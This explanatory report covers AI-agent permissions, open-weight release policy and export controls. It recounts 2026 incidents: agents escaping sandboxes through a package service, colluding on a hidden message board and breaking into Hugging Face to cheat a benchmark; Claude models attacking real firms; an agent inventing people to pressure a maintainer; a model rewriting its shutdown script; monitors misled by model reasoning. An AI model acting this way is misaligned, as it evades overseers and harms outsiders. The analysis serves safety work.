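| Passwords and keys | One key that can propose changes to this repository and expires that day | The programmer's login and every key saved on the laptop | Altering other programs, or opening the patient database |
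| Commands | Editing code and running tests | Any command, with administrator rights | Deleting files, or switching off the logs |
| Spending | A few dollars of computing | The hospital's cloud account | Renting hundreds of machines |
| Time | An hour or two | As long as it takes | Trying ever stranger methods all weekend |
| Human approval | The programmer reads the change before it goes live | None | Putting faulty code on the live booking site |

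The surplus access matters whenever the agent does something its user did not intend. The agent might misunderstand the task, or it might open a file in which an attacker has hidden instructions for AI systems, a trick called prompt injection. With the permissions in the second column, a misled agent could still ruin its copy of the booking program, but the programmer would have a chance to notice the damage before any patient used the program.

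Permissions also have to be judged together. An agent can leak patients' records if it can both read them and send data out, for example by browsing the web, but not if it can do only one of these. An agent without internet access may still gain it through a flaw in an internal service that it is allowed to use and that can reach the internet.

The programmer could also just tell the agent to work only on the booking program, and such instructions do help. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in preliminary experiments, a model could become over 100 times less likely to break into outside systems when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. But a blocked connection works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

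Someone who must approve every one of an agent's commands will soon approve them without reading, so it makes sense to save human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing code or paying for something. Developers have begun to give routine checks to other models. In one mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews any command that needs extra permissions, then blocks it or asks the user.

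### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI ran its hacking tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where agents could run commands but had no direct internet connection. The agents could install software through an internal package service, which was connected to the internet so that it could fetch packages. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, but the network restrictions were still supposed to contain the agents.

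The agents got past the boundary by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. They also had more access than they needed. Installing a package only requires reading files, but according to OpenAI's technical report, many agents shared a login that also let them write files to the service. From May 2026 they used that login to leave one another messages, although most were supposed to work alone.

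Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

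The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, the test with 898 repaired flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Many agents already had the secret string that counts as an answer, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they obtained it. So they looked for proper solutions on Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how agents obtained the string, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

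OpenAI could have stopped the tests earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. One internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. A security alarm went off on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the package service, and repaired it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later. OpenAI began stopping the tests after another alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

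Afterwards, OpenAI removed the package service from the environment where its agents run. It is putting high-risk work behind two independent layers of network controls and has barred that work from reaching the internet, even through another service. The only exception is a monitored cache of web content for particular tasks. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the unreleased model that had caused most of the damage. The two-week pause in training its newer models gave staff time to test the new defences.

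OpenAI now also requires automated monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. For models like Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. After an alarm of the most serious kind, staff must pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

According to OpenAI, this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had already used this incident to improve the monitor, so the result is a poor guide to how well it would detect an unfamiliar one. The 30-minute rule may matter more, because in June OpenAI received an alarm but let the test continue.

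### An internet connection left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open, so the models did not have to bypass any restriction to get online.

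Three models responded differently once they found real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

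In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew much of that defence, concluding in a fuller assessment that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model usually continued its attack in repeated runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

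The same assessment adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed and which went undetected for more than six months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Before this fourth disclosure, the office of US Representative Casar had written to Anthropic, objecting that the earliest incident known at the time had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

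Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When it resumed outside tests, it asked evaluators to follow new rules:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection leads to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox.
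- Before a test, the evaluator checks the sandbox and has the model try to escape from it under close supervision.
- The instructions specify which targets and actions are allowed. They tell the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

### Internet access on purpose

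AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

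AISI did not limit what the agents could do online. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitor designed to stop them during a run. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. A general security alarm eventually detected unusual data transfers, and staff ended every run within an hour.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are rough because one agent was responsible for much of the activity and later agents found instructions it had left online. They are still more informative about what happens once an agent can reach the internet than Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006, because many of those 141,006 runs may never have had a working connection.

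AISI already used finer network controls in all its other tests and is now building them for these exercises. Staff must justify internet access each time, and new monitors will be able to block actions while an agent is working. AISI will also check more carefully that each task has a permitted solution, because faulty instructions had led some agents to think there was none.

### What isolation costs

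Cutting an agent off from the network can make its work impossible. On 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents received a spreadsheet task that needed files from Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After working on it for a long time, the agent tried to break into the package service, one of the few tools it had.

Too few permissions can therefore cause trouble, just as too many can. But more access would not always have helped. On 13 May, another agent had web access but couldn't find a file it needed, so it tried a stranger's Hugging Face credential that had leaked online. Both agents needed an acceptable way to give up, and OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

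Instead of allowing full internet access or none, operators can limit an agent to a list of approved sites or stored copies of web pages. Each of these options adds a service that someone has to secure, and OpenAI's package service was itself meant to reduce direct contact with the internet. The work also takes a lot of staff time. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new features.

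How much access limits reduce an agent's usefulness depends on the job. An agent repairing the booking program needs so little access that strict limits have almost no effect on its work. A penetration tester's agent needs a network connection, attack tools and permission to use them on live systems, and would be useless without them. The tester can still restrict it to the addresses in the hospital's contract, stop it at the end of the agreed period and keep other clients' passwords out of its reach.

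### Are established controls enough?

Several experienced security practitioners think ordinary methods can control most of the danger, as Johnson reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026). Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wants companies to restrict agents' permissions, monitor what they do and detect unusual behaviour. He accepts that this will reduce capability and speed somewhat, but considers that a familiar problem. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the incidents seriously but objects to people using them to argue that AI will hack everything and then kill everyone.

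Much of the evidence supports them. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. AISI already had the network controls it needed but had not used them in this exercise. OpenAI's agents had a login with too many permissions, and staff let the tests continue after a warning. Ordinary alarms about network traffic and account activity eventually exposed the agents at both AISI and OpenAI.

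Matt Tait, who used to work for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees no chance of Anthropic's best models copying themselves and running outside anyone's control, because they need specialised machines that essentially exist only in data centres. He may be right, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to copy their model, which kept running on OpenAI's computers while they worked on other people's.

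The break-in is also the best reason to doubt that access limits will hold. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents still found flaws that nobody knew about, then found another way out within days of the first repair. Human attackers discover unknown flaws too, and security engineers usually respond by adding overlapping controls, so that a single failure doesn't let an attacker through. OpenAI now recommends this, and it still calls least privilege vital. But more than a thousand agents that share discoveries can search every layer for gaps at once without getting tired.

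A newer weakness of monitoring is that a model's reasoning can mislead the monitor reviewing it. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its three main incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour, but one that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that worried the company most, which involved Mythos 5. The model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled both the model and the monitor. An alarm that checks only network traffic cannot be misled in this way, but it may miss a harmful action that resembles normal work.

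The practitioners' view also depends on companies applying the controls in time. AISI accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning that might be the last.

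Most of these failures occurred in hacking tests with safeguards switched off, so they do not show how often a customer's coding agent would attack a stranger. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all left gaps, even though they employ specialists who expect models to misbehave. A hospital that gives an agent the programmer's login has fewer people to notice a mistake, so it has more reason to start with only the permissions the repair needs.

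## Do the limits survive when model weights are published or stolen?

A hospital can limit its own AI agent because it controls the computer the agent runs on. Someone who downloads a model's weights runs the model on their own computer and sets its permissions, and most of the developer's other limits stop working too.

### What a download leaves behind

Classifiers run on the developer's servers, so people who download a model don't get them, and could switch them off if they did. Monitoring works only if conversations pass through the developer's computers. Identity checks apply to accounts, and nobody needs an account to run a model on their own machine. The developer also can no longer withdraw the model. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 could cut off every user at once because the model's weights had never been public.

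DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its models' weights and also runs them as an online service, so the two can be compared. The AI safety organisation Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model did so 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

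A downloaded model at first declines the same requests as the original because its refusals are part of the weights. But those refusals come from training, and anyone who has the weights can train the model again. In EleutherAI's experiments with biology, safeguards added late in training usually failed within a few dozen steps of further training. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that refusals barely hindered its tests even without retraining. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but the testers easily got past these refusals.

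If the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data, a downloader has to supply it himself. He also needs a powerful machine. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, takes at least 217 GB, far more than the memory of an ordinary laptop. But people can rent such machines. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt on one of its practice networks cost $46 with the earlier GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus.

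### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026 AISI gave open and closed models the same hacking tasks, looked for the closed model that did about as well as each open one, and counted the months between their release dates. It used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require ten years' experience in security. It also used practice networks such as The Last Ones.

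GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and about as well on the networks as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore estimated the lag for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. By December 2026, its estimate was four to six months.

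These figures describe the best open model, and other open models may be further behind. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had never been among the best models at hacking.

The method also measures only how long ago closed models could do what open models do now. If progress is uneven, that is a poor guide to when open models will match today's best closed ones. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps in April, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat them.

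Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in mid-July, did not repeat them. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. The main results in UK AISI / CAISI (2026), with the more exact scores that The Decoder gives, were these:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
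| Flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones, out of 32 steps | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 could score 32.2% without completing an exploit because ExploitBench gives credit for intermediate stages. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network.

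The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the table compares the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get from them. If an unvetted user asks a closed model for an exploit, a classifier will probably block the request, whereas K3 will try to help. K3 may well be more useful to that user, even though it is the weaker model.

### Did blocked answers make Kimi K3 weak at exploits?

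K3 came much closer to the leading models on general tests than on exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, could explain the difference. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best answers from Claude Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attacks, so a large set of Claude's answers would include plenty of ordinary programming but hardly any exploits. A model trained on them might learn to program well without learning to carry out attacks.

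If this is what happened, classifiers also keep hacking skill out of other companies' copies, a side effect their designers would welcome.

The evidence for the theory is thin. Kratsios's accusation is not proof, and Fable 5 had been public for at most six or seven weeks when K3 came out, although Moonshot could have used answers from older Claude models. GLM-5.2 also failed to complete a single exploit, and K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the other two measures in the table. CAISI's figures since early 2025 show Chinese models improving but staying behind American ones, so K3's result doesn't need a special explanation. Moonshot's account of K3.1 Pro also counts against the theory. The company found hacking exercises among its practice problems, and if K3 trained on similar ones, it did not depend on Claude's answers to learn hacking.

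GLM-5.3 provides a better test. Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) kept the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gave it much more training on tasks, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The company reports that in about two months the model's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and that the number of tasks it solved on ExploitGym, the larger collection of repaired flaws, rose from 29 to 105. These results suggest that GLM-5.2 mostly lacked this kind of training, which a developer can supply without anyone else's answers.

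Blocked answers may still have held K3 back a little. A laboratory could test this by training two copies of a model on Claude's outputs, adding exploits to only one copy's training data, and comparing the two. But even if blocked answers did hold K3 back, GLM-5.3 shows that another developer could overcome a similar weakness within weeks.

### What can defenders fix in four to seven months?

AISI concludes from the lag that defenders who have the best closed models can use those months to find and repair flaws before attackers get equally good models without safeguards.

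Four to seven months is much too short for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Between May and November 2026, they patched about 100 flaws a month from Anthropic's reports. At that pace, they would fix 400 to 700 in the time available, or 9 to 16% of the November backlog. Companies that employ people to maintain their own code, such as Claude Security's customers, are in a far better position.

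A preparation period may do nothing for organisations that are slow to install patches, like the British hospitals that WannaCry hit. It could even make things worse for them if it produces many patches, since attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch.

Defenders also don't all start at the same time. Large companies got Mythos Preview in April 2026, but independent researchers could not apply for a Mythos model with fewer blocks until October, after GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August. Mythos Preview had solved 157 ExploitGym tasks with two hours for each. Z.ai reported 105 for GLM-5.3, so an open model had reached about two-thirds of Mythos Preview's total in less than five months. The comparison is rough, because different teams ran the tests and Z.ai adjusted its time limits for the speed of the model. If it is even approximately right, the large companies had a useful head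 start that independent researchers did not get.

If the gap closed completely, attackers and defenders would get each new ability on the same day. Defenders would keep some advantages, such as access to their own source code, and a developer could still search important software for flaws before releasing a model. But the blocks on closed models would become hard to justify, because they would interrupt honest users while attackers got the same help from a downloaded model.

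The gap could also widen if developers of open models held back their best ones. Several leading Chinese companies began doing so in the second half of 2026.

### Z.ai waits two weeks

On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Until the weights were published, only selected security partners could use the model for such work, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai says the model's hacking ability grew faster than it had expected, though it had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities.

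Two weeks is long enough to run more tests and strengthen refusals, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals. It is also very little time for patching. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. When it announced GLM-5.3, it had made 53 of the flaws public and was keeping nearly all the rest secret while it notified the projects. Maintainers usually get 90 days to repair a flaw, but anyone with enough computing power could download GLM-5.3 after 14 days and start looking for the same flaws.

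Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control how people use or modify GLM-5.3 once the weights are public. Its licence contains one safeguard, which requires a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This makes some sense, because a large cloud company serves many users and could put classifiers around its own copy. It doesn't affect criminals, who are unlikely to follow the licence.

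### Alibaba keeps its flagship

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without publishing its weights and promised smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. By 4 December, it had made one of them available for download. The Business Times' *China’s top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* presents the decision to withhold Qwen4-Max's weights, along with Tencent's and Moonshot's removal of hacking material, as part of a response to the Chinese government's concerns.

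Money is at least as good an explanation for keeping the best models closed. In *The open-source runway*, Jordamøn (2026) traces the policy to September 2025, when Alibaba released Qwen3-Max without its weights, and reports that each of its leading models since then had stayed closed. By January 2026 people had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times, and many of those users also needed cloud computing, which Alibaba sells. The company wants $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years. Giving away smaller models while keeping the best one private serves that goal whether or not the best one is dangerous.

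### DeepSeek sets conditions

In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company would publish even its most powerful models, according to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*. On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy, in which it says it remains committed to open weights but sets conditions for releasing them. A model approved for DeepSeek's online service now needs separate approval before the company publishes its weights.

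DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. It compares them separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, because a model with a mediocre overall score might still be the best in the world in one of these areas. The comparison puts the model in one of three levels.

| Level | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
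|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but behind the leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, tests without safeguards, approval by its ethics committee, and consideration of a gradual release |
| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | As for L2, plus documented evidence that the model is safely below the red lines |

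If DeepSeek cannot show that margin, it may delay the release, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. The policy does not close any existing model.

The best part of DeepSeek's policy is the testing. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will remove its outside safeguards before it tests a model for open release, so that the results reflect what a downloader would have. A developer that tested only its filtered online service would learn very little about what the downloaded model can do.

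The comparisons with other models are a weaker part of these rules. Under the L1 rule, a release should add little danger because something stronger is already available. But if one careless company publishes a very capable hacking model, DeepSeek can release anything weaker under its standard procedure. The L3 threshold also moves. A model that DeepSeek holds back in March could drop to L2 by September with the same abilities, because closed models have improved.

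The red lines ought to prevent this, since they don't depend on what competitors have done. However, DeepSeek bases them on expert judgement, with no fixed numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full analysis. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, and the teams that test models must be independent of those that release them, but the company still makes the final decision. Future releases will come with a statement of the risks the company assessed and its reasons for publishing, which outsiders can check.

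### The case for publishing weights

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that restrictions mainly weaken defenders. Attackers already have open-weight models that are only months behind closed ones, and they can remove the refusals and train the models further for attacks. They also have good reason to avoid closed models, where specialist teams watch for them. Saxe therefore thinks that blocking a closed model mostly affects honest users. He would make the strongest closed models widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse.

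Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain, because they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. He writes that a skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation without AI, whereas defenders are losing and so have a strong reason to adopt it.

The record supports some of this. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to investigate a break-in at the company after American models had refused to help. Attackers use open models too. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to The Business Times. But the GTG-1002 group carried out its campaign with Claude, a closed model, despite the risk of detection. Nobody can say which kind of model attackers prefer, because companies can monitor misuse of their own services but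 not of models run on private machines.

The claim that skilled attackers can already get in almost anywhere is also a reason to worry about powerful open models. If it is true, these models make the most difference to people who are not experts, and there are many more of them. Defenders' numbers and computers help only if defenders act quickly, and Anthropic's figures for open-source patches do not show that they do. Saxe wrote on 1 July 2026 that the feared crisis had not arrived. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two weeks later, but that was an accident with a closed model, so it is weak evidence about the danger of open ones.

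Saxe's other main argument is that if American companies stop publishing strong models, much of the democratic world may come to depend on Chinese ones to run its servers. He considers that a greater danger than giving attackers better tools. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, also expect the spread of Chinese open-weight models to change which countries rely on which technology.

Open weights reduce the usual risks of relying on a foreign supplier. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' details to anyone, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the hospital's copy. But the developer could have trained the model to behave badly in rare circumstances, and nobody can yet rule that out by examining the weights. A hospital would be wise to restrict a downloaded agent's permissions as carefully as those of any other agent.

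Published weights also help researchers. The experiments on unlearning and on *Deep Ignorance* all required retraining models and looking inside them, which the public cannot do with Claude or GPT-6 Astra. AISI's team that studies how models work needs access to weights for some of its research.

### Why a release is hard to judge in advance

The best argument against publishing a very capable model is that the developer cannot correct a mistake. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely* quotes what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote when he delayed the company's open-weight model in July 2025: "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model. After its release, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. It was eventually withdrawn from distribution,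 but copies still circulate widely.

Careful testing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, as Tencent did when it ran GLM-5.1 inside its Atuin system. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested, its developer can add a classifier or suspend the model. The developer of an open model can't do either, so open models need a wider margin of safety from the start.

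That argument is weak against a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. It is strongest against a model that would be the first open one able to do something new, such as writing reliable exploits for a modern browser. Even then, waiting has a disadvantage, mostly for defenders without access to closed models. But a company that waits six months can still publish, and by then more of the flaws the model could exploit may have been repaired.

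### Could someone steal a closed model?

Theft could have the same result as publication. Anyone who copied the weights of a closed model could run it without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or identity checks, and train away its refusals. A thief who took one of OpenAI's specialised Cyber models would have fewer refusals to train away, because OpenAI trained those models to refuse less.

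The usual scale for protection against theft comes from a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND identified 38 ways of attacking a company to get its weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover. It described five levels of security, each designed to stop a more capable kind of attacker, from amateurs up to the best-resourced states. RAND estimated that an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states have more than an 80% chance.

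In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Reuters could not independently confirm the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said publicly that neither had fully reached level 3, which she considers well below what is needed against China. Anthropic had conceded in an August risk report that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers, and wrote that no leading developer had reached the necessary level, according to The Free Press Journal (2026).

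There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen either company's models, but this is only mildly reassuring because a competent spy would try to leave no trace. TIME's *Exclusive Report* described an earlier theft of intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre, without saying whether it included weights.

At level 3, the companies' defences should stop most criminals, the people most likely to attack a hospital for money, so the limits on closed models can still work against them. The limits are less secure against a capable state, and the preparation window could end on the day of the theft without defenders knowing. A state would probably keep a stolen model to itself to hide the theft and preserve its advantage, so the model might never reach ordinary criminals. The state would still need a data centre to run the model at scale, but a major power has one.

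Rosen says better protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures slow research. Anthropic says it has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules for computers used in development, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. OpenAI says it protects its models with several layers of security, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to.

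## What have governments restricted?

In June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from giving two of its models to foreigners without a licence, and the company switched both models off for everyone. The government used export control law, as it had for encryption in the 1990s. In 2013 it also agreed with other countries to control spyware exports.

### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies needed the State Department's permission to export it, and mass-market software got approval easily only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web, made a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke the export version in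 eight days using computers at French research institutes.

The rules also made an odd distinction between printed code and the same code on disk. In 1994 the State Department let Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* leave the country but ruled that a floppy disk with the book's source code was a munition. Supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, later printed its source code in books, carried them to Europe and scanned them.

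Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised and its code. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. Four years later, two of three judges on a federal appeals panel sided with him. They reasoned that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The licensing rules let officials block publication without a firm deadline, clear limits on their discretion or review by a court. The panel stressed that its ruling covered source code and did not treat all software as speech.

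*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 before the court could do so. In *Junger v. Daley*, also in 2000, a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the controls.

US export controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption for some years, partly because companies disliked maintaining both a strong version of a product and a weak one for export. But the controls did not keep encryption exclusive to the United States. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Software also continued to support the weak encryption after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites, including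 American ones, into using the short keys of the 1990s.

### Spyware and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, such as lasers and sensors, and each country then controls those items under its own law. In December 2013 the members added tools for "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. The additions covered the systems that create, deliver and direct intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

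Security researchers objected mainly to the last item, because an explanation of how to exploit a flaw is technology for developing intrusion software. The US Commerce Department's 2015 draft rule drew more than 200 comments, nearly all hostile. Researchers might have needed a licence to report a flaw to a foreign software maker, or to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. HP withdrew that year from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty.

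The United States dropped the draft and went back to the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The American version took effect only in March 2022, with a further exception for most cybersecurity exports.

The control did give governments a way to act against spyware companies. In 2016 Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling to Turkey without a licence. But a licence requirement stops only the sales that the licensing government opposes. Israel, which is not a member but has similar controls, approved exports of the spyware Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists.

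Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement took four years to exempt ordinary defensive security work from their export controls, and American companies then waited more than four years for a final US rule. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, restricted Anthropic's models with a single letter.

### A voluntary order

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the order was a scaled-back version of a draft he had rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns.

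The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help the government select those partners.

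The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and it directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Its section on new models expressly does not authorise requiring a licence to release one.

Lawyers expected the order to have more effect than the word "voluntary" suggests. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points to the administrative structure it sets up, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Congressman Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticized the order for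 leaving companies too free.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several possible gaps. A major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the danger. The government would also collect details of powerful models and their weaknesses in one place, making its systems a target for spies.

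### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter, effective immediately, requiring a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to require one company to get a licence for something the general rules may allow.

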